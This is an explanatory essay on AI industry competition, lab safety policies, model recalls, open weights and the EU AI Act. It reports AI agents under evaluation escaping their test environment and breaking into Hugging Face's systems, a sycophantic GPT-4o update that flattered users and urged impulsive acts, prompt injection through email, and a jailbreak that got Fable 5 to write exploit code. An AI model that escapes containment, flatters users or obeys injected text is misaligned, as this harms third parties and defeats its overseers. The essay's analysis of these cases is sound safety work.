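The rules may also have encouraged trailing players to gamble. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked nothing by playing unsafe unless it helped them catch up. In reality, a company that releases a dangerous model can cause a disaster even if it is behind its competitors.

A game like this can show that rivalry can lead people with no particular taste for risk to make unsafe choices, but not how often that happens in companies. All the participants had a rival, so the experiment could not measure how much difference competition made. Companies also have several rivals at once, as well as regulators, staff who may resign and customers who may prefer a safer product. The players knew exactly how much speed they gained by being unsafe, which no AI company knows. And the harm fell only on the player who took the risk,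 whereas much of the harm from a faulty AI system would fall on other people. That last difference probably makes the results too optimistic, since the players had more reason to be careful than companies have.

### Do AI labs resemble NASA before *Challenger*?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses real disasters instead of a game. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 and killed seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, NASA became more comfortable with the damage. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. A practice that broke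 the original safety rules had slowly become normal without anyone needing to act maliciously.

Barkett and colleagues look for four mechanisms from this tradition in *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They argue that all four now operate inside AI companies.

| Mechanism | In the disasters | In AI companies, according to Barkett and colleagues |
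|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's launch schedule had slipped, and people urging caution had to prove a launch unsafe | People urging caution have to overcome those urging speed |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Each release without a disaster makes stricter standards harder to defend |
| Secrecy caused by structure | At Three Mile Island, operators handled faults informally, and warnings did not reach people who could act | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
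| Weakening of outside oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis for the aviation regulator | Companies write, test and enforce their own safety policies |

One objection is that the three cases were chosen after they had gone wrong. In an invented example, 90 out of 100 organisations handling dangerous technology show all four mechanisms, and five of the 90 have a disaster. Someone who studied only the disasters would find the mechanisms every time. But only about 6% of the organisations with the mechanisms would have had a disaster, and most would have operated for years without one.

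Barkett and colleagues partly accept this. They explain that they picked the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and that the cases show how the process works, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of the same process in every industry examined, including oil, healthcare and rail. They take this as support, and it does suggest the mechanisms are real. But if nearly every industry shows them, finding them at an AI company does little to predict a disaster there.

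Their evidence about AI companies has a similar problem. They point to safety researchers who resigned and publicly criticised their employers, but satisfied staff had no reason to make a statement. The authors concede that "consistency is not proof", since the resignations and the companies' changes to their safety policies would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

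Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or risky practice is becoming normal. In the first case, changes to safety policies should follow new information about safety. In the second, they should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should grow more permissive. The researchers left coding the policy changes for future work, but the policies are public.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

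Several of these policies explicitly allow safeguards to change if competitors are less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Unlike most of the 2020 emergency orders, the clause sets no date or condition for restoring the original safeguards.

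Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework warns that the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a comparable reservation in a footnote, along with a promise to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

The argument for such clauses is partly reasonable. If a rival's model will already explain how to build a weapon, a second company that blocks the same question prevents little harm and may lose customers to the rival. But every company can make this argument about the others. They can end up in a race to the bottom that none of them intended, because each can correctly say that weakening its own safeguards adds only a little risk.

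These clauses resemble a strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model of their game. "Conditionally Safe" players begin with safe development and then copy their rival's last move. Two such players stay safe for the whole race unless one makes a mistake. If one plays unsafe by mistake, the other copies it in the next round, and the two then take turns playing unsafe until the game ends. Among companies, a false rumour about a rival's safeguards could have the same effect, which makes OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first the most valuable of its conditions.

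In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. It argued that the world could be less safe if one careful developer paused while others pressed ahead. That argument had been a reservation in a footnote, but it was now part of the policy's central reasoning. This is close to what Barkett and colleagues predict for a company that is drifting. But the same revision committed Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and getting outside reviews of them, which its earlier policy had not required in that form. These commitments suggest that Anthropic was not only trying to loosen its rules.

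The time allowed for testing may matter as much as the written policy. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to test new models for dangers from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true, because automated tests can repeat known checks quickly, but people need time to think of dangers nobody has listed.

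### How outsiders checked Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's reports show in unusual detail how a company applies its own rules. Its policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company whose models improve themselves might move faster than anyone can check. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force from July 2026 says Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

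In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

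METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

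The public statement was accurate in the narrowest sense, since a speed-up of 1.97 is less than two. The larger problem is that the speed-up is hard to measure precisely. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. When the range is that wide, the company can decide for itself when a threshold of exactly two has been reached.

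In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

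Outsiders cannot fully judge who was right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason if one worries about a race, but it also means that competition reduced what the public could check. The Royal Statistical Society had objected to a milder restriction on its exam experts in 2020. METR accepted the arrangement on the condition that it could disclose whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it made that disclosure.

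In this record, oversight does not simply erode, although Barkett and colleagues' theory would suggest that it does. METR had already criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's previous report, and METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version in response. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed passages from it, but did neither. For the November assessment, it gave METR internal data and interviews with staff. Access for AI evaluators grew within one year, whereas Boeing's regulator lost its independence over decades. However, the evaluators still depend on the company's permission, which it could withdraw as quickly as it granted it.

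The August report also disclosed a failure that no outsider had caught. Anthropic's classifiers, the software filters meant to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its estimate of that risk for the earlier period. Similarly, some American states bought identity checks in 2020 but did not apply them to everybody. A safeguard can be announced and installed without covering everything it is supposed to, and users have no way to tell. In a separate commentary on the report, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with publishing alarming information it could have withheld.

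### Releases that companies held back

Companies do sometimes delay a release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had few rivals in 2019, so it lost little by waiting.

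A later delay is better evidence, because OpenAI was under more pressure. In July 2025 it was about to release its first language model since GPT-2 with open weights, which are trained parameters that anybody can download and keep. Chinese companies already had popular open-weight models, and OpenAI had postponed its own once before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it again, saying the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the model back after release. During or around the delay, OpenAI staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still did not reach the company's own danger level. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than a month after announcing the delay.

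Anthropic tightened its safeguards at a competitive moment. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a higher level of protection against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need this protection, but reasoned that it could no longer rule this out. The players in the experiment who went first with unsafe development did the opposite, and they had no regulators, customers or staff to answer to.

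These examples show that companies sometimes delay releases despite competition, but they can't establish how often. Companies announce the delays that make them look responsible, and a firm whose product is late for other reasons may blame safety. The delays were also short. Nobody outside the companies can list the models that should have been delayed but weren't.

Holding back a public release also no longer keeps a model out of use. Anthropic's August report covered models it had not released, and AI companies use their strongest unreleased models in their own research. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of how, in July 2026, AI agents that were still being evaluated escaped from their test environment by chaining together several software flaws, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Postponing the agents' public launch would not have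 prevented the break-in, because the safeguards that failed were the ones around OpenAI's own tests.

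## Which early AI deployment choices would be hard to undo?

A company that releases an AI model decides whether to keep it on its own computers or let people download it, and which other software the model can operate. Customers choose how much of their work to build around it, and governments choose when their rules begin. Some of these choices are permanent, but a supplier can reverse others within a day.

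| Choice | Who could undo it | Main cost of undoing it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model only on the supplier's computers | The supplier, or a government that orders it to | Interrupted work, unhappy users | Several withdrawals observed |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody, once others have copies | No way to do it; defenders bear the cost | Permanence is certain; much of the expected harm is a forecast |
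| Connecting AI agents to other software | Whoever runs each connection | Rebuilding connections, giving up some automation | Unprotected servers observed; long-term dependence is a forecast |
| Buying AI for offices, hospitals or recruitment | The buyer, often only when a contract ends | New software, retraining | A few cases; most of the worry is a forecast |
| Postponing legal duties | Legislators | Passing another law | Postponement observed; further delay is a forecast |

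### Models on the supplier's computers

Most people use AI over the internet through a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can replace the model for everyone at once, much as Zoom updated its meeting software in 2020.

OpenAI had to reverse an update in April 2025. On Friday 25 April it finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version,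 which took about 24 hours.

The fault came partly from the way OpenAI trains its models. During training, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the software adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

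OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the user trial went well. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good.

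The repair reached every user, including those who hadn't noticed a problem, so OpenAI had no old approvals to recheck. But the repair could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and OpenAI published no estimate of how many had quit a job or started a fight that weekend.

### A recall ordered by a government

A US government order forced Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either version. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

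The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. This was an identity-proofing problem like those of 2020. With a nationality check already in place, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers, but the check would have required a passport or similar document from an enormous number of people and wrongly rejected some of them.

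The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including competitors' products, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The company also argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that argument, but it tested its claim about weaker models on named models that outsiders can also use. The government's letter had given no details of its concern.

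Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers got the model back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

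The technology site ServeTheHome reported that its reviewer had been making good progress on a software project with Fable 5, but the work stopped after the shutdown because the older models were much less accurate at it. Nobody has published a total cost. It was probably modest because the product was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would probably cost far more. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of another shutdown could hang over the company's planned stock-market listing.

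### When users want the old model back

People may depend on a model even if its supplier can easily withdraw it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest run of any model after the original. OpenAI removed it when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought it back as an option within days.

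*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on the model for work, including one about a creative business that had lost its "partner" without notice. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment, and nearly six in ten fitted none of the study's ten categories. Because so few accounts wrote the posts, the figures describe a vocal group and can't show how typical its members were. Posts that described the removal as taking away people's choice were also more likely to talk about users' rights. Lai reports this as an association, which can't show that the lack of choice caused the protest.

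OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had more warmth and more settings for tone. If ChatGPT still had at least 500 million users, that was at least half a million people, but most people who had once used GPT-4o had already switched. The six-month reprieve had made retiring it much easier. The DEA had hoped for a similar effect when it planned to close its prescribing waiver to new patients first.

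The protesters were also defending a product that its maker considered less safe. Wu records that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with GPT-4o, among the improvements in GPT-5. Users' dependence on the old model delayed the change, just as patients' dependence on remote prescribers delayed the DEA, but OpenAI did not need anyone's consent or have to write a rule. Pierson's point that laws have no single owner who can correct them does not apply to a hosted model.

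Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, workplaces and universities can switch on some older models for a limited period while they adapt their procedures. Individuals had fewer options. According to Fortune, some built their own versions of GPT-4o before the deadline, but these could only imitate it. OpenAI still offered programmers a fixed copy from November 2024, but by Wu's account it never issued one of the later version that ChatGPT users had known. Only OpenAI can reverse the retirement, which it could do in an afternoon.

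### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model altogether. Once the developer publishes the weights, "these options are lost permanently", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect after publication, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain it, and AISI has described removing such safeguards as quick and cheap.

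A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, as the release of Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched the model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below that of the newest closed models. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks, TechInformed reported. Moonshot then published the weights.

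Moonshot had up to eleven days to add protections or cancel the release. It still has a licence that requires some businesses selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement. The licence might give Moonshot grounds to sue a company that ignores it, but Moonshot can't use it to recover copies that criminals have downloaded.

How much harm follows depends partly on how good the published models are. Researchers usually measure this as the delay between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well.

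| Measured by | Models or date | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months, in hacking |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average, in general ability |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months, in hacking |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months, in hacking |

AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ran them through simulated attacks on computer networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on the long attacks. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI did not tune the open models for the test, so it may have slightly underestimated them. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses different tests,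 so its October figure does not show that the gap had widened since July.

Open models can also be cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost about $1.19 with a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, although that model did not get as far.

AISI treats the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, but its warning is a forecast. Two closed models made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. If open models followed four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November. But AISI cautioned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump, and Kimi K3 had not done so as of July.

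Evidence of actual misuse came in the autumn. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, though experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that hacking software had become cheap to use with "capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to AI services.

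So both open and hosted models contributed to the rise, but the NCSC did not say how much of it came from open models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without them. Epoch AI's more worrying result comes from a laboratory, where a newer open model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

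Arthur assumed that nobody can change a technology after someone adopts it. That was wrong for Zoom, but it is true of a downloaded model. The closest parallel from the pandemic is an approval that stayed in force after officials tightened the check. But a state unemployment office had a list of its old claims and could have reviewed them, whereas nobody has a list of everyone who has a copy of Kimi K3.

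Dependence matters little to whether the release of an open model can be undone, although it explains much about remote prescribing. Even if every law-abiding user switched to a safer model, the old copies would still be available for misuse. For the same reason, lobbying by companies that profit from open models can influence whether a model is released, but the copies would remain available afterwards without it.

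Some customers want permanence. AISI notes that open weights give people a dependable base that no supplier can alter or retire, which the #keep4o protesters lacked. Users can also run the model privately, and researchers can study it in ways that closed models don't allow. Uren (2026), a cybersecurity commentator, argued that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Anthropic's most capable models moot. This seems too strong, because a few months' delay gives software companies time to fix flaws before the ability to find them becomes freely available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and Moonshot took one approach in between when it briefly hosted its model, with outside tests, before releasing the weights. This would have been a better safeguard if the test results could have stopped the release.

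### Connections between AI agents and other software

An AI agent is more useful if it can read a calendar, search a company's files or place an order. Each of these connections used to need its own code, so linking ten AI applications to twenty services might take 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one, or 30 in all.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is such a standard. It works roughly like this:

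1. The AI application connects to an MCP server, a program that sits in front of a service such as a calendar.
2. The application asks which tools the server offers. The server returns a list, with a description of each tool and the information it needs.
3. The application passes these descriptions to the model along with the user's request.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, for example a date and the name of a guest. The application sends this to the server, sometimes after asking the user to approve it.
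5. The server does the work and returns a result, which the application adds to the text the model is reading.

The protocol's first version left developers to decide how a server on the internet should check who was connecting to it. Four months later, in March 2025, a revision added an optional standard method based on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user logs in with the service itself, which gives the application a token for limited access, so the application never sees the password. A revision that June made it harder for a dishonest server to reuse a token elsewhere.

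Security companies soon found many servers without protection. In July 2025 Knostic located 1,862 MCP servers that were reachable from the public internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 showed their list of tools without requiring a login. That December Bitsight counted roughly 1,000 exposed servers that required no authorisation. Astrix Security examined the published code of more than 5,000 open-source servers. About 88% needed some kind of credential, but 53% relied on long-lived keys, which a thief can use until someone cancels them, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

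These companies sell protection against the problem they were measuring. An open server is also not always a mistake, since one that searches public documentation doesn't need a password. Knostic's researchers requested lists of the servers' tools but did not use the tools, so they did not establish how many servers would have exposed private data. Still, it seems unlikely that all 119 operators meant their servers to be open to everyone.

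The connection standard itself looks hard to replace because so many applications and services already use it. But developers can repair this weakness without replacing the standard, by adding a login to their servers. Something similar happened with work documents and notaries, where remote access stayed and officials improved the checks. The repair is slower than Zoom's because thousands of separate operators each have to make it, and nobody can force an abandoned server to update.

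A login does not protect an AI agent against prompt injection, in which text the agent reads is written to look like an instruction. If an agent reads its owner's email, for example, a stranger can send it a message containing such text. The agent may follow the instruction even though the email server has correctly verified the owner's account.

Programmers faced a similar problem with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for a name or address, and careless software runs it. Developers can largely prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the NCSC explains that current language models enforce no such boundary. They receive the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one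 body of text and have to work out which parts to follow.

A filter would therefore have to judge meaning. "Forward this to the accounts team" is an ordinary request from a colleague but an attack when it comes from a thief. The same request can also be worded in countless ways, so blocking known phrases isn't very effective.

Developers have made progress by training models to resist these attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that the attacks' success rate had been falling, but that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time (1 − 0.5^0.1). As with remote identity checks, a defence that stops most attempts can still be weak against someone who keeps trying.

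According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises assuming that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and limiting the damage it can do. A company might let an agent that reads incoming email draft replies but not send money. This restriction is easy to set at the start and harder to add once the company has reassigned the staff who used to approve payments. A plausible forecast is that organisations will resist taking permissions back from their agents, because the benefits of automation are visible every day and a successful attack may go unnoticed.

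### AI that organisations buy

Government departments, hospitals and employers usually buy AI as part of a larger product or service, so they can't change the model themselves. They can end the contract, but only on its terms, and must then connect a new system to their records and retrain staff. Buying AI this way also lets its use spread without a new decision, as when American hospitals applied their existing risk score to COVID-19 patients.

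The US government's dealings with Anthropic suggest that an official warning from one department is not enough to end a government's use of a supplier. Earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, Bove reports. Yet Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts in July, and federal agencies were among the more than 100 organisations that the government allowed to use Mythos 5 in late June. Agencies have different needs, so this doesn't prove that they couldn't have stopped using Anthropic's models.

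Lost skills may be harder to replace than software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help them spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before they had got used to the AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

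This was a comparison over time, not an experiment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may also have contributed to the drop. If the AI did cause it, a hospital that switched the AI off would provide worse care than it had before adopting it, at least until its doctors regained the habit of looking carefully. The study did not follow them long enough to show how quickly that happens.

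Staff turnover could make the loss of the ability to work without AI permanent. Consider a hypothetical hospital where a tenth of the specialists leave each year and all their replacements have trained only with the AI. After five years, 59% of the specialists would have experience of working without it (0.9^5), and after ten years, 35%.

This case is closer to David's example of the typewriter keyboard, which lasted because typists had learned to use it, than to the pandemic measures. Most of those measures left the earlier procedure available, but a hospital that has let its manual skills fade can't readily go back to working without the system.

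Some purchased systems are easy to correct. HireVue, an American company that sells video interview software to employers, once scored applicants partly by analysing their faces. Privacy campaigners complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. The company dropped the feature in 2020 and announced this in January 2021, saying that facial analysis added little to its analysis of applicants' words. Employers did not need to buy anything new. But removing a feature helps only later applicants. To help someone the feature had marked down unfairly, an employer would have to reopen a vacancy that someone else had filled, which is the same problem as with re-verification.

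There is little evidence on the other costs of leaving a supplier. Few organisations publish what they paid to leave an AI system, and many contracts are too recent to have ended. Claims that public services are already locked into their AI suppliers are therefore mostly forecasts.

### Rules that begin later than planned

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems. They include software that sorts job applications or decides who gets public benefits, and AI in products such as medical devices. Suppliers must assess the risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and let people oversee it. The EU had planned to apply these duties to most stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products a year later.

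It then postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of 12 months, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. DEA also extended its prescribing waiver close to the deadline, because the replacement arrangements were late.

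Legislators can reverse the postponement only by passing another law, which is unlikely while the standards remain unfinished. But the duties need no further legislation to begin, because the new dates are already in the Act. The health-privacy waiver of 2020 similarly left the old rule in place. However, American doctors had complied with that rule for years and knew how to do so again, while nobody has yet had to meet the EU's high-risk duties.

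The pandemic cases suggest that whether the dates move again depends on whether the standards are ready and how many organisations would have to stop using something they rely on. Each organisation that installs a recruitment tool or benefits system before December 2027 adds to that number. Suppliers that would gain from another delay are also well organised, as telehealth companies were. Firms that have already paid to comply may argue against one, because it would help their less careful competitors.

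The Act could also leave early systems permanently under weaker rules. As originally written, it required high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began to meet them only if their design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission's proposal moved the cut-off along with the duties. Under that proposal, a private employer could install a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without its supplier ever having to meet the high-risk requirements, while an identical tool from another supplier, first sold a month later, would need the full set of tests and documents.

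## When is it worth deploying before safeguards are ready?

Until December 2027, companies can sell high-risk AI systems in the EU without meeting most of the duties written for such systems. American states took a similar risk in 2020, when they paid unemployment claims before they could check who was claiming. Whether such a risk is reasonable depends on what people would lose by waiting and how easy it is to correct mistakes afterwards.

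### What people gained from haste

The typical state started its programme for freelancers 38 days after Congress created it. Most of the money went to people who were entitled to it, and somebody who had just lost their whole income could not have waited for the state to build an identity system. Remote prescribing had a similar justification. For a patient six hours' drive from the nearest psychiatrist, the alternative to a video appointment was often no treatment, so it would be unfair to compare it only with a careful examination in person.

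These arguments support paying quickly and treating people remotely, but they don't justify every missing check. Flagging shared email addresses or searching a prescription database would have delayed hardly anyone.

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is the best example of moving quickly without giving up the main check. Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, and the previous record, for mumps, was about four. The government launched the programme in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December. More than 90,000 Americans died of COVID-19 the following month, so every month saved mattered greatly.

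The programme saved time mainly by doing things at once that companies normally do one after another. A company usually waits for good trial results before it pays for a factory, because most experimental vaccines fail. The government paid for factories and ordered doses during the trials, accepting that it might have to throw some of the doses away. Companies also overlapped the stages of their trials. Pfizer paid for its own development, but it had a federal order worth $1.95 billion if its vaccine succeeded.

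The trials stayed large. Pfizer and Moderna recruited about 74,000 volunteers between them and gave half a placebo. The Food and Drug Administration also asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose, even though this delayed authorisation. The government risked money on vaccines that might not work, but it waited for the trial results before giving them to the public.

Even good trials missed a rare side effect. In April 2021 officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 22,000 people would have about a 2% chance of including even one case. Officials found the cases because doctors were reporting side effects, and they resumed vaccination ten days later with a warning. Deploying quickly was safer here because officials were still looking for problems and could stop.

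### What a way out is worth

Economists call the value of being able to change course later "option value". A two-period example shows what it depends on. A system brings in 10 per period, but there is a 30% chance that it has a flaw costing 25 in each period the system runs. One period of use reveals any flaw, and withdrawing the system then costs 5. Suppose, for now, that an organisation that waits one period also learns of any flaw, perhaps from laboratory tests.

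| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with a way out | 10 − 0.3 × 25 = 2.5 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 | 8 |
| Wait, then deploy only if there is no flaw | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| Deploy now, with no way out | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Being able to withdraw the system is worth 3 here, and it is the only reason that deploying now beats waiting. If withdrawal cost more than about 8.3, waiting would be better. If it cost more than 15, the organisation would be locked in: it would keep running a system it knew to be faulty, because a flawed system loses only 15 a period (25 − 10). Waiting is also better if the chance of a flaw is above one in three, even when withdrawal costs little.

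Being able to reverse a deployment also helps only if somebody notices the flaw. If one period of use reveals it half the time, deploying now is worth 6.5, less than waiting. Deploying now is better only if the chance of noticing is above two-thirds. A forged deed can go unnoticed for years, and Anthropic took eleven months to find the gap in its weapons filters, so this condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

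These totals count everybody's gains and losses, but only some of them may fall on the company. If the company bears 5 of the flaw's 25 in losses and the public bears the rest, the faulty system still earns the company 5 a period. Shutting it down would mean spending 5 and losing those earnings, so the company would leave it running.

The example also assumes that enough good periods can make up for a large loss, which is wrong for a disaster that nobody can recover from. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose keeping AI systems away from decisions that are very hard to reverse, however well the systems perform. Their proof that this would keep people in control nearly assumes its conclusion, but the rule is sensible for decisions that cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights.

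### When waiting teaches nothing

The example so far assumes that an organisation learns about the flaw while it waits, but some flaws appear only in use. If the organisation waits for a period and learns nothing, it faces the same 30% risk with only one period left to benefit. Waiting is then worth 2.5, less than deploying with no option to withdraw.

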